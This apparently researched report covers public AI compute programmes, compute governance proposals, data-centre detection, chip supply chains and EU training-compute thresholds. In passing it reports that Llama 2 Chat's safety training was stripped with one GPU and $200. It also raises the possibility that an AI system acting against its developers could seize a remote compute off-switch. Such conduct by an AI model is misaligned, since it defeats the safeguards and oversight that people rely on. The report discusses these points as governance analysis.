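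The NAIRR pilot has few chips of its own. It matches researchers with machines at federally funded centres, which also serve other users, and with services that companies donate. *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026) lists the hardware machine by machine. Colossus 2 has over 1,000 times as many H100-equivalents as the pilot's newest chips provide. The largest donation with a published size is one million H100-hours from the cloud company Voltage Park (*5 Ways the NAIRR Pilot is Expanding Access to AI Research Resources*, 2025), which equals 114 chips running for a year. In January 2026 the pilot listed the cloud offers from NVIDIA, Amazon and Google as "on pause".

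Applicants to the NAIRR Pilot write up to three pages, at least two reviewers read them, and a committee matches successful projects to machines. The process takes up to three months, plus one to three weeks to set up accounts. A newer "start-up" award takes two weeks to review and lasts up to three months. The pilot sets no upper limit on requests, but if demand exceeds supply it cuts awards or moves them to other machines, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*.

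NSF is turning the pilot into a lasting service. Bruch (2026) reports in *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* that NSF awarded $35 million over five years for an operations centre led by the San Diego Supercomputer Center. The money pays for coordination, a web portal and user support. NSF also plans to spend $100 million on organisation and training at up to ten regional hubs, where partners are to provide most of the computing. Senators reintroduced a bill in 2026 to give NAIRR a permanent legal basis, after earlier attempts had failed to become law, according to FedScoop's *Senators take another swing at bill to codify federal AI resource*.

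Some states have moved faster. In November 2026, construction began on New York's research supercomputing centre at the University at Buffalo, part of an initiative worth more than $500 million (Monterose, 2026, *New York AI Supercomputing Project Starts Construction*).

The Department of Energy has far more hardware than NAIRR, but it built Frontier and Aurora mainly for simulation and shares them among all the sciences. The 110,000 new chips, in two machines called Equinox and Solstice, are for AI. The department also leads the Genesis Mission, a federal effort to speed up science with AI. According to Antena 3's *O companie nouă donează Casei Albe 100 de milioane de dolari*, citing Politico, a new company called National Compute planned to give the mission $100 million in computing credits. At $2 per chip-hour, that would rent about 5,700 H100s for a year, four times the number of NAIRR's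 newest chips.

An AI Factory is a supercomputing site with staff who help companies and researchers use it for AI. EuroHPC, the European body that runs the programme, pools money from the EU and its member countries. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) calls EuroHPC the clearest existing case of shared computing organised in layers, with national centres inside a European body. The gigafactories, by contrast, would depend heavily on private investors who will expect a return.

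India's government mostly subsidises chip rental instead of buying machines. Private data centres offer chips through public tenders, the third of which added 3,850 GPUs and 1,050 of Google's TPUs, according to *Sovereign AI* (2025). Users pay about 65 rupees (75 US cents) per chip-hour, less than half of what Epoch AI estimates Anthropic paid in 2024.

### What one award buys

NVIDIA's contribution to NAIRR gives a project at least four of its DGX servers for at least a month, according to AInauten's *NAIRR Science Program Reshapes Scientific Research, Powered by NVIDIA AI Infrastructure*. Each server has eight accelerators, so the minimum for a 30-day month is 4 × 8 × 720 = 23,040 chip-hours. If the chips are H100s running 16-bit arithmetic at 40% utilisation, they perform about 3.3 × 10^22 operations in that time.

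With 20 tokens of text per weight, training takes 6 × 20 × (weights)² operations. The award of 3.3 × 10^22 operations could therefore train a model of about 17 billion weights on 330 billion tokens, with nothing left for trial runs. If the team kept half of the award for trial runs, the largest model would have about 12 billion weights. Training Grok 4 took 15,000 times as much compute as the whole award provides.

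Measured training times support the estimate. Khandelwal and colleagues found that eight H100s would need 32 days to train Pythia-6.9B, an openly released model with 6.9 billion weights. That is 6,144 chip-hours, so the award would pay for three such runs and most of a fourth. A team could use these runs to test whether different training data produce different behaviour, although the results might not hold for much larger models.

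Studying a finished model takes much less computing power than training one. Interpretability research, which tries to explain how models work internally, often uses sparse autoencoders. These are small networks that rewrite a model's activations as a longer list of features, few of which are active at once, in the hope that people can interpret them more easily. Training one for each of the 80 layers of a 70-billion-weight model, with a billion tokens of text and 131,072 features per layer, would take about 720 chip-hours, plus about 100 to run the model. Storing the activations would take 16 terabytes per layer, so a team would probably process them as the model produces them.

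An evaluation can take even less computing power. Suppose a team runs DeepSeek R1 on 500 tasks, with ten attempts at each and 50,000 tokens per attempt, for a total of 250 million tokens. At the 739 tokens per second per H100 that SemiAnalysis measured, generating them takes 94 chip-hours.

| Study | Chip-hours | Share of award |
|---|---|---|
| Train a 17-billion-weight model once | 23,040 | 100% |
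| Train Pythia-6.9B once | 6,144 | 27% |
| Sparse autoencoders for all 80 layers | about 820 | 3.6% |
| Evaluation with 5,000 attempts | 94 | 0.4% |

Real projects repeat such studies many times with different settings, so they would need several times as much computing power. Even so, one award could support a substantial programme of work on models with downloadable weights. Awards at the University of Utah support work that includes detecting misalignment in language models and studying the accuracy and bias of compressed ones (Atkins, Miller and Cuma, 2026, *Unlocking AI Research Opportunities with the NSF NAIRR Pilot*). A Cornell team used a start-up award to build a simulated environment that tests whether AI systems can tie and untie knots (NSF, *NAIRR at 2 years*).

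### Arguments for and against public computing power

Supporters of public compute argue that people outside AI companies should be able to check those companies' claims. Besiroglu and colleagues point out that companies may hesitate to publish research that exposes weaknesses in their products. In their sample of 94 NeurIPS papers presenting new models, all-academic teams released their code about 81% of the time, and their statistical model implies about 49% for all-industry teams. The gap matters more now that most leading models come from companies. Stanford HAI found that developers withheld the training code of 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025.

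More chips would help with only part of this scrutiny, however. METR's study of Anthropic depended on internal records, which a public supercomputer could not have replaced. Public supercomputers are most useful for testing general claims about how models learn, which researchers can do on models they train themselves.

Students need access to large machines to learn how to run large jobs, and the companies that later hire them benefit from that training. Public machines can provide this access and also support work with no obvious market, such as models for neglected tropical diseases or for languages with few speakers. Besiroglu and colleagues recommend giving priority to research of this kind, and to safety and interpretability, instead of just handing out more computing power.

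Critics object to the cost. Utah and partners including NVIDIA are spending $50 million over five years on a state-wide machine with 264 H200s, or about $189,000 per chip, compared with roughly $32,000 per H100-equivalent for Colossus 2. The Utah figure probably covers services and running costs that the Colossus 2 figure leaves out, but small buyers also have less bargaining power than companies that order hundreds of thousands of chips. This is an argument for building a few large shared machines rather than many small ones.

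Public machines also age quickly. In January 2026 NAIRR still offered 472 V100s, a chip that NVIDIA introduced in 2017. Together they have about as much 16-bit computing power as 60 H100s. Old chips remain useful for teaching and small experiments, but they take up space, power and staff time. Renting avoids this problem but has a higher hourly price.

Much of the public money also goes to one supplier. The ten chip types that appeared most often in Hao and colleagues' papers were all made by NVIDIA, and students who learn on its software are likely to keep using it. NAIRR does include machines from Cerebras, Graphcore and Intel, which weakens the objection a little. Public purchases are too small to affect chip prices much.

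The most serious objection is that public programmes cannot reach the frontier whatever they buy. Ellen Zegura, a senior NSF official, accepts this in FedScoop's *NSF's AI agenda*, saying that NSF "will be priced out of" the very highest end but that researchers need to be "in shooting distance" of it so that good ideas have a way to grow. Stanford HAI gives some support for this more modest aim, reporting that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, matched Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer weights, thanks to careful selection of its training data. However, the institute is much better funded than most university groups, and several benchmarks do not give a full comparison of the two models.

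More public computing power might also widen the gaps between universities. Allen and Taufer (2026) report in *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* that researchers at the most research-intensive American universities made up about 71% of users of NSF's shared machines from 2014 to 2023 and used roughly three quarters of the computing time. Researchers at smaller institutions often teach more and have fewer colleagues who can help with a proposal. A staff member who can get a program running may help them more than a larger allocation.

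Public money therefore seems best spent on machines of a few thousand modern chips, with enough support staff, for experiments that need control over training. Trying to match the largest companies' training runs would cost far more and probably fail.

### Cloud credits and access to companies' models

Cloud credits let a researcher rent machines without waiting for a government to build them. They suit short bursts of work, such as a single large experiment before a deadline, but are expensive for steady use. Khandelwal and colleagues estimated that a server with eight A100s cost under $200,000 to buy, but about $650,000 to reserve from Amazon for five years. The purchase price leaves out electricity and staff, so the true gap is smaller. Credits also run out, and a team that has built its work around one company's cloud may have to pay to continue.

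Access to companies' models lets researchers study the behaviour of the most capable systems, which they cannot do on public machines. This access is usually through an API, which lets a program send requests to a model on the company's computers. An API is enough for many evaluations, but it does not let researchers examine the weights or change how the company trains the model. The company can also withdraw a model, which makes old results impossible to repeat. *The Future of Artificial Intelligence and the Mathematical and Physical Sciences (AI+MPS)* (2025) notes that research grants are rarely set up to pay for APIs.

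Besiroglu and colleagues propose "structured access", in which a company lets approved researchers study a model more deeply under controlled conditions. This would help with scrutiny more than any plausible amount of public computing power, but the company would still decide who gets access unless a law or an independent body set the terms. Companies have the same conflict of interest when they give credits to the people who test their products.

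Even free access may go unused. *After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) examined ten programmes that offer academics AI models, credits or computing time, six of them run by AI companies. Six of the ten did not say how long access would last, and seven published no measure of use or results. Lavinda also described trying to use an award of 25 places on a company's service for scientists. Her university required a review even of free AI tools, and eighteen days after requesting one she had received only an automated ticket.

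## The argument for governing AI through computing power

A government that runs a public supercomputer influences AI research by choosing who may use it. Compute governance extends that idea to machines the government doesn't own. It means using control over computing power, or information about it, to influence how people develop and use AI. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the standard case for it. Its 19 authors worked at universities, research institutes and OpenAI.

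Their argument has five premises:

1. Compute matters for advanced AI. The most capable models need enormous amounts of it, and adding more improves performance fairly predictably.
2. Compute is detectable. Large clusters fill big buildings and draw a lot of electricity.
3. Compute is excludable. Whoever holds a chip can stop other people from using it.
4. Compute is quantifiable. People can count chips and look up their speed.
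5. The supply chain is concentrated. A few companies control the main steps in making AI chips.

They conclude that compute is the easiest input to AI for governments to regulate, though not that governments should always regulate it. They also rate the other inputs, and the finished model, on the same properties:

| Property | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
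| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Supply chain concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

The ratings are judgements, but the reasons behind them are plausible. Data and algorithms are information, so once a company publishes an algorithm, anyone can copy it at almost no cost, and a million people can use it at once. In the 1970s the US government tried to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm and failed. Companies can keep their data and methods secret for a while, but thieves can still copy them. A chip, by contrast, has a fixed capacity, so one person's job leaves less for others, and its owner can unplug it.

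Governments regulate most products by punishing harmful uses and leaving development alone. Sastry and colleagues give two reasons why this would not be enough for the most dangerous models. Running one copy of a model takes few chips, so a regulator could not find every copy after someone stole or published the weights. The harm may also depend little on how widely people use the model. For example, one user who obtained the design of a new pathogen from the model could pass it to anyone.

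### Visibility, allocation and enforcement

The paper describes three things governments could do with compute. One is to gain visibility, which means knowing who is developing and using advanced AI. A government could estimate a company's capabilities from public information about its data centres, require cloud companies to check the identity of large customers and report very large jobs, or join an international register of AI chips.

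Allocation means changing who has compute. Public programmes such as NAIRR give researchers computing time, and export restrictions keep chips from rivals. The paper also considers a government reserve of chips, large enough that releasing or withholding them could speed up or slow down AI progress.

Regulators could use computing power to enforce rules on AI. A regulator could have cloud companies refuse large jobs from a developer that has not passed a safety audit. Manufacturers could make chips that exchange data quickly with only a few others, so that buyers could not join thousands of them into a training cluster. Chips could also carry a digital licence that the regulator renews, and slow down or stop when it expires. The most drastic idea is to require several parties to sign electronically before a very large training run can start. US nuclear weapons have a similar safeguard that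 requires more than one authorised person to unlock them.

The authors disagree about which of these measures are desirable, and call the shared start switch speculative. They also warn that criminals, or an AI system acting against its developers' wishes, might seize control of a remote off-switch and shut down computers that people depend on.

### The access effect and the performance effect

The compute used to train notable AI models grew 350 million-fold in 13 years, doubling about every six months. The number of operations a dollar could buy took two years or more to double, so most of the growth came from higher spending. Companies would be unlikely to increase spending this much if compute made little difference.

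Critics reply that the compute needed for any given ability keeps falling. In 2017, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on the ImageNet test cost more than $1,000, and by 2021 it cost $5. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, analyse what such improvements do to the balance between large and small developers. They write a model's performance p as

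p = f_a(f_h(i)),

where i is the money a developer spends on training compute, f_h converts money into operations and f_a converts operations into performance. Better chips improve f_h and better algorithms improve f_a. This has two effects. The access effect is that reaching a given performance costs less, so more developers can reach it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys better performance, and this benefits the richest developers too.

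If algorithms improve sixfold a year, as in the estimate by Ho and colleagues discussed earlier, and the price of an operation halves every two years, a dollar buys about 8.5 times as much effective compute each year as it did the year before. A developer with $10 million could then match a model that costs $1 billion today in a little over two years. A company that still spends $1 billion at that point could train with 100 times as much effective compute as the smaller developer.

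The leader's advantage shrinks if performance has a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so a hundredfold lead in compute gives almost no advantage there. The advantage grows if the leaders raise their spending faster than others or keep their best algorithms secret. If a model's weights are released or stolen, others can use the model without paying to train it.

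How much the access effect weakens compute governance depends on what makes a model dangerous. If the danger comes from being ahead of other models, regulators can concentrate on a few very large developers for as long as more compute keeps producing better models. If it comes from a fixed level of ability, such as being able to design a pathogen, controlling compute only delays the spread of that ability, by about two years in the example. Pilz, Heim and Brown think governments should use the delay to prepare. Leading developers could tell governments what their models can do, and could use those models to find and repair software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. The three warn that in biology, attackers may keep the advantage even when defenders have better models.

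Some dangerous models may never need much compute. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took less than 10^23 FLOP to train, under a 5,000th of Grok 4's total. Sastry and colleagues accept that compute governance could not catch a harmful model of that size without burdening many harmless ones. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) argues that compute became shorthand for capability partly because it suits the way agencies already run export controls, with thresholds, shipping licences and infrastructure audits, and that relying on this shorthand leaves strategic blind spots.

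The amount of compute used in a single training run has also become a weaker guide to a model's capability, as the modest training totals of Anthropic's 2026 models show. Companies still need many chips for their experiments, so the premise that compute matters holds better for a company's total compute than for the compute used to train one model.

### Finding data centres from above

Epoch AI's database of AI data centres is a good test of detectability, because its researchers work almost entirely from public evidence. In satellite images they look for rows of cooling units, backup generators and an electrical substation, which together distinguish a data centre from a warehouse. They then estimate the power of the computing equipment as

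IT power = cooling capacity of each unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead,

where the overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. From the power, and from what they know of the owner's purchases, they infer the type and number of chips.

The method works well when researchers identify the equipment correctly. At a Google site in Omaha, Nebraska, they counted seven cooling towers and estimated a capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit listed the water flow as 144,480 gallons per minute, which converts to about 212 megawatts. For Stargate Abilene, six sources gave figures of 139 to 190 megawatts per building, and the researchers settled on 147. Where they could check the cooling model against other evidence, its estimates were between 77% and 118% of the reference figure, though manufacturers' specifications suggest that errors could reach a factor of two. At Microsoft's Fairwater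 site in Wisconsin, the researchers first mistook one type of cooler for another and got 1.5 gigawatts, which is impossible for a building of that size.

The database began with 13 American sites holding about 15% of the world's AI computing power, and its coverage grew quickly, reaching an estimated 46% by 3 December 2026. The 90% confidence interval is wide, from 30% to 79%, partly because the world total is itself an estimate. Even large sites can be hard to measure, because a standard Amazon data centre can hold tens of thousands of chips with no obvious cooling equipment outside.

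Detection from public evidence is weakest in China, the country American policymakers most want to watch. Only three of the 86 sites in Globaia's *The Build-out*, a visualisation of the database, are Chinese, which Globaia attributes to the limits of open sources. Epoch AI estimates that Horinger, Zhangbei and Wuhu have about 264,000 H100-equivalents between them, roughly a tenth of the 2.5 to 2.8 million that ChinaTalk gave for the whole country.

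Governments have better tools for finding computing clusters than research organisations, including spy satellites and the power to demand records. *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, from the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, treats satellite images as one of several methods for checking future AI agreements, because permits and company statements are not reliable enough alone. An owner could put a cluster underground or inside another factory, though Sastry and colleagues expected this to raise costs a lot and knew of no AI supercomputer built that way. Epoch AI's results come mostly from owners who were not trying to hide their clusters, so they are weak evidence of how well a determined government could hide one.

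Splitting a frontier training run across distant sites would make it only slightly harder to detect. In the 10-gigawatt run that Epoch AI analysed, the 23 sites would average more than 400 megawatts each, over twice Horinger's capacity. Runs over the open internet can use much smaller sites, but they remain far below the frontier.

### Excluding users and measuring use

An owner can easily move compute from one user to another, as SpaceXAI did when it rented all of Colossus 1's chips to a competitor. Excluding a particular user is harder. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 technical mechanisms for controlling AI chips and finds that the main weakness of identity checks is that a customer refused by one cloud company can divide the work among several others. Companies could close this gap by sharing running totals of each customer's chip-hours, but competitors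 in different countries would have to cooperate.

Restricting access to computing power also works much better before a model is trained than after. Researchers removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat with one graphics processor and $200, which was possible because Meta had published the weights. Denying them access to large clusters would not have prevented this.

A regulator can count chips to work out how much computing their owner could have done, and so rule out some uses. A cluster of 10,000 H100s running at 8 bits and 40% utilisation performs about 6 × 10^25 operations in 90 days, so its owner could not have trained a 10^26 FLOP model on it in that time. A cluster of 100,000 chips could have trained one, but the count would not show whether it did, because the owner might have spent the 90 days training one large model, answering customers' questions or choosing advertisements.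 If a customer rents the chips, even the owner may not know what they were used for.

Electricity readings alone also cannot show whether a computer is training AI. LineShine drew about 42 megawatts while it solved equations for the TOP500 ranking, about as much as 33,000 H100s in ordinary servers would draw before cooling. Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring would mistake other work for AI training.

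Cloud companies already record the number and type of chips each customer uses, when the chips run and how much data moves in and out. Heim, Anderljung and colleagues explain in *Computing Power and the Governance of AI* that companies can use these records to tell training from inference without reading customers' files. Inference needs constant internet traffic to serve users, whereas training usually reads data stored nearby. In one set of tests that Ansari cites, software recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. Nobody has systematically tested it on customers who disguise their work, and accuracy falls when customers spread their work over several cloud companies.

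Regulators depend on figures that developers report. Ansari found that neither the EU, the United States nor the UK had an independent technical way to check them. The H100 already has circuits that count its operations, but engineers designed them for debugging, and someone with control of the chip's internal software could tamper with them. According to an estimate he cites, leading chip companies would take 18 months to four years to develop a secure meter, which would take another four years to become widespread.

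Sastry and colleagues wrote that computing power can be "easily measured, reported, and verified". This is true of a chip's speed and roughly true of the number of chips in a building. It is true of what the chips do only if the user or the cloud company cooperates.

### From lithography machines to cloud companies

A company such as NVIDIA or Google designs an AI chip's circuits. A manufacturer, usually TSMC in Taiwan, prints them onto silicon using machines that project extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Sastry and colleagues name the Dutch company ASML as the only maker of those machines. Memory companies supply the fast memory that sits beside the processor. Cloud companies buy most of the finished chips and rent many of them out.

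The table combines estimates from Epoch AI and the market research firm Counterpoint. The manufacturing figure comes from Lahiri's *What Is Going on With Taiwan Semiconductor Stock on Friday?*, and the memory figures come from 송's *TSMC도 최대 실적·CXMT 글로벌 첫 10%… 미중 추격도 빨라졌다* (2026).

| Step | Largest companies | Change |
|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | ASML, the only maker | – |
| Chip design | NVIDIA, over 60% of AI computing power | Custom chips gaining |
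| Contract manufacturing | TSMC 75%, Samsung 6.4%, SMIC about 5% (third quarter of 2026) | TSMC up from 65% in the second quarter of 2024 |
| Memory (all DRAM) | Samsung 38%, SK Hynix 25%, Micron 24%, CXMT 10% (second quarter of 2026) | CXMT up from 4% a year earlier |
| Ownership of AI chips | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, 71% together (end of 2025) | Up from 63% in early 2024 |

Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026) reports that another research firm, TrendForce, put TSMC's share at a record 72.5% in the second quarter of 2026, close to Counterpoint Research's 73%. These manufacturing shares cover contract chip-making of every kind, so they understate TSMC's hold on advanced chips. In 2020 it had about 90% of the contract market for the most advanced ones.

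Chip design is becoming less concentrated. Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026) reports a forecast that shipments of custom AI chips, which companies such as Google and Amazon design for their own use, would grow 44.6% in 2026, compared with 16.1% for general-purpose graphics processors. This does little to weaken control at the manufacturing step, because TSMC makes the custom chips of the five largest cloud companies as well as NVIDIA's chips.

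TSMC faces new competitors in making the most advanced chips. Intel and Samsung both brought 2-nanometre chips, the newest generation, to market in the first quarter of 2026, ahead of TSMC, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026). They have taken little business from TSMC so far. Lahiri's figures show TSMC gaining share in the third quarter as it expanded its own 2-nanometre production, while Samsung was still trying to raise the proportion of usable chips on each wafer.

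China's progress matters more for governance, because a Chinese supply chain could escape controls that depend on American, Dutch and Taiwanese companies. SMIC, China's largest contract manufacturer, had 5.4% of the market in the second quarter against Samsung's 5.9%, according to Evertiq's *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue hits record* (2026). CXMT's gains are mostly in ordinary memory rather than the specialised memory that AI chips need. Both companies are therefore further behind in AI than in overall market share, but they are growing. Sastry and colleagues warned that denying China chips would give it more reason to build a separate supply chain, which would in time remove the means of control.

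Timing is a problem for hardware controls. By Ansari's figures, a secure meter that engineers began developing in 2027 would be widespread between about 2032 and 2035. He argues that the period in which a few companies make nearly all advanced chips may last no longer than that.

### Privacy, science and power

Some people oppose compute governance even if it would work. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024) accept part of their case in *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute*, writing that "some things are better ungoverned".

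One fear is surveillance, because people use computers for their health, money, politics and friendships, and a government that monitors computing could learn almost anything about them. Sastry and colleagues propose to leave out consumer hardware and small-scale AI entirely. They estimated that data-centre AI chips made up less than 1% of the high-end chips produced in 2022, and only about one in 400,000 of all chips. Cost also separates large-scale AI from everyday computing. At the price Epoch AI estimates Anthropic paid in 2024, and with the chips running at 16 bits and 40% utilisation, 10^26 operations on rented H100s would cost about $135 million, which is more than any household and almost any university spends.

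The boundary between regulated and unregulated companies may not hold. People could train models on many linked gaming cards, though more slowly, and a rule that covers a few companies today will cover more as ordinary businesses use more compute. Regulated companies also have secrets to protect. A rival who knows how much compute went into a model can estimate the cost of copying it, and a regulator that collects such figures gives spies a single place to steal them from. Some advocates of governing AI through compute therefore want regulators to collect as little as possible, and hope for methods, still largely undeveloped, that would reveal only whether a computation followed the rules.

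Scientists have particular reason to worry about such rules, because their work resembles AI training in the ways regulators can most easily observe. Both use thousands of linked chips for days and draw steady power. Limits on how fast chips can exchange data would slow down weather models, whose processors swap data at every step. Exempting non-AI chips does not solve this, since laboratories now buy AI chips too. The 110,000 AI chips that the Department of Energy announced for Argonne would together exceed 10^20 operations per second, the threshold for large clusters in a US executive order that has since been revoked. However, public centres could prove what they are doing more easily than companies, because their users already describe each project when they apply for time.

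Abuse of power by governments is a harder problem, because an official who can switch off a company's chips can also use that power to punish a critic or favour a friend. Sastry and colleagues list safeguards that a legislature could write into law, such as limits on what information regulators may demand, public consultation, court review, whistleblower protection and independent inspectors. These safeguards depend on courts that can overrule the government. A state without such courts could adopt the same monitoring and licensing tools without the safeguards.

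Compute governance could also strengthen the largest companies. They can afford lawyers and compliance staff that start-ups cannot, and they may persuade regulators to write rules that suit them. Cloud companies would be in an especially strong position, because they would police customers who are sometimes their competitors. Google, for example, rents computing power to Anthropic. Sastry and colleagues point out that a cloud company has a financial reason to approve too many customers, and a company that competes with its customers has a reason to obstruct some of them. They recommend that regulators make the decisions and cloud companies only carry them out. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* observes that the same monitoring could also serve a shared public system, in which users who break the rules face gradually stricter penalties.

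Several of the 19 authors, including the lead author, worked at OpenAI, so readers might suspect that the argument favours AI companies. Heim and colleagues call that suspicion healthy. The proposals would put most of the new duties on companies like OpenAI, but these companies may also gain if the rules make it harder for others to catch up.

The authors would reserve advance controls, as opposed to penalties after the fact, for harms too large for anyone to pay for afterwards, and would review every control at least once a year. They also expect some dangerous capabilities to escape control as training gets cheaper. For these, they recommend developing defences first, on the large machines that governments can regulate. The access effect determines how much time there is to do this, and publishing or stealing a model's weights can reduce that time to zero.

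## Legal duties triggered by training compute

Legislators have adopted compute thresholds, a simpler form of compute governance than digital chip licences and international chip registers, which are still proposals. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a developer takes on legal duties or regulators presume that a model needs closer inspection. The threshold is 10^25 FLOP in the European Union and 10^26 FLOP in California and New York.

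### A cheap first filter

Developers release far more models than a regulator could test, and most tests need a finished model. But a company knows roughly how many operations a large training run will take before the run starts, because it has to reserve the chips in advance.

Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) gives the standard defence of legal thresholds based on training compute. It begins with the general argument for compute governance, that compute tracks a model's abilities and is easy to measure. It adds that a company that cuts its compute to stay under a threshold will usually get a weaker model, and that thresholds don't affect small developers because large runs are expensive. Heim and Koessler would use thresholds only to identify models that deserve attention. A developer whose model crossed one would have to notify the regulator and have the model evaluated,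 and the results would inform which safeguards it needs.

Sara Hooker, then head of the AI company Cohere's research lab, argued against compute thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She wrote that the link between compute and risk is uncertain and changing quickly, because small models had repeatedly outperformed much larger ones and developers could add abilities after training, for example by giving a model tools. She also thought governments had a poor record of predicting which threshold would matter. When she wrote, hardly any released model had reached the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP, so that threshold was a guess about future models. If governments insisted on thresholds, she wanted the thresholds to change with the field and to be combined with other measures of risk in an index.

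Neither side claims that compute measures danger directly. They disagree about how many dangerous models a compute threshold would miss, and about whether regulators have a better tool they can use before a model exists.

### The European rule

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that offers a model in the EU, wherever the company is based. The details below come from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which are not binding but describe how the Commission will enforce the Act.

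The Commission uses a lower figure, 10^23 FLOP, as a rough test of whether a model is "general-purpose". A model normally qualifies if its training used more compute than that and it can generate text, speech, images or video. A weather model or chess program does not qualify, even if trained with 10^24 FLOP, which reduces the concern about burdening scientists. Providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data.

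The EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high-impact capabilities" and poses a systemic risk. Its provider must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Open-source developers of such models lose their exemption from some documentation requirements.

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the compute threshold or learning that its model will cross it. The Commission expects companies to estimate total compute before the main pretraining run begins, so it can learn of a model months before release. The provider may argue that its model does not pose a systemic risk, but it bears the burden of proof and cannot base its case on a promise of good safeguards. Its duties continue while the Commission decides. The Commission can also designate a model below the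 threshold as a systemic risk.

The compute threshold is fixed, but the capability standard behind it rises as models improve. High-impact capabilities are those that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models", so a model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP might have qualified in 2023 but could well fall short in late 2026. Its provider would still have to notify the Commission and argue for an exemption.

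The EU duties have applied since August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026 (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026). It can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

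The EU also amended the Act in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*. The amendment gave companies more time to meet the rules on "high-risk" uses of AI, such as some uses in hiring. It did not suspend or defer the duties on general-purpose models, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, from a website that tracks the law, counts 11 changes and finds that none rolled back a rule already in force.

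### What counts towards the total

The Commission's general rule is that a provider should count all compute that contributed to the model's abilities. This covers much more than pretraining:

| Counts | Need not count |
|---|---|
| Pretraining and fine-tuning | Evaluations and safety testing |
| Generating private synthetic data, including data the developer throws away | Generating synthetic data that anyone can download |
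| Any other compute that directly adjusts the weights | Failed experiments and exploratory research |
| Training of older weights that the developer builds into the model | Training a larger "parent" model whose outputs teach this one |

In the guidelines' example, a developer that generates 100 synthetic data samples and trains on the best ten must count the compute used to generate all 100. The guidelines do not discuss reinforcement learning by name, but the same reasoning would cover it, since the model's failed attempts help determine how the software adjusts the weights. Developers need not count the compute used to train the separate models that score those attempts.

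The last row of the table leaves a large gap. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a strong one. Suppose a company has a model with 400 billion weights, which took 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train, and uses it to generate a trillion tokens. At two operations per weight for each token, that takes 8 × 10^23 FLOP. The company then trains a 30-billion-weight model on these and other texts, 10 trillion tokens in all, which takes 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP. The small model's total is 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP, about a quarter of the EU line, even though it has some of the large model's ability. Counting the large model's training would create a different problem, because every small model distilled from a large one would cross the line.

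The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever the precision, so a cluster that switches from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic can at least double its operation count in the same time.

Providers may estimate total training compute from the hardware or from the model's design. The estimate must, in their best judgement, be accurate to within 30%. A company that reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP could therefore have used 1.04 × 10^25, just over the 10^25 threshold, and still have followed the rules.

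### A worked estimate

The guidelines approximate the training compute of a dense language model as 6 × (weights) × (tokens). For a model with 400 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens of text, this gives

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

The model's training compute is 3.6 times the EU threshold and 36% of the American one. Training it on 20,000 H100s, using 16-bit arithmetic at 40% utilisation, would take about 53 days.

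Reinforcement learning could raise the total to 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP. Generating 5 trillion tokens of attempts would take 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and adjusting the model's weights on all of them would take another 1.2 × 10^25.

For a mixture-of-experts model, the formula should count only the weights used for each token. DeepSeek reported training V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the EU threshold. Counting all 671 billion weights would wrongly give 6 × 10^25, six times the threshold. V3 was one of the best openly available models when it was released in December 2024, yet its pretraining compute fell well short of either threshold.

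### Companies that modify someone else's model

When a provider continues to train its own model, the Commission treats the result as the same model and adds the new compute to the old total. A model could therefore exceed the compute threshold after its release.

A company that modifies another company's model becomes legally responsible for the new version only if the change is large. As a guide, the Commission suggests a threshold of a third of the compute used to train the original. For the model in the example, which took 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP to pretrain, the threshold is 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, equivalent to training on another 5 trillion tokens. The threshold is relative because retraining a large model on a given amount of text takes more operations than retraining a small one.

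If the modifier does not know how much compute the original developer used and cannot estimate it, as is often the case, the threshold for a model that poses a systemic risk is a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24. The modifier in the example would reach this threshold after training on only 1.4 trillion tokens. The Commission accepts that few modifications are that large today and calls the rule "primarily forward-looking".

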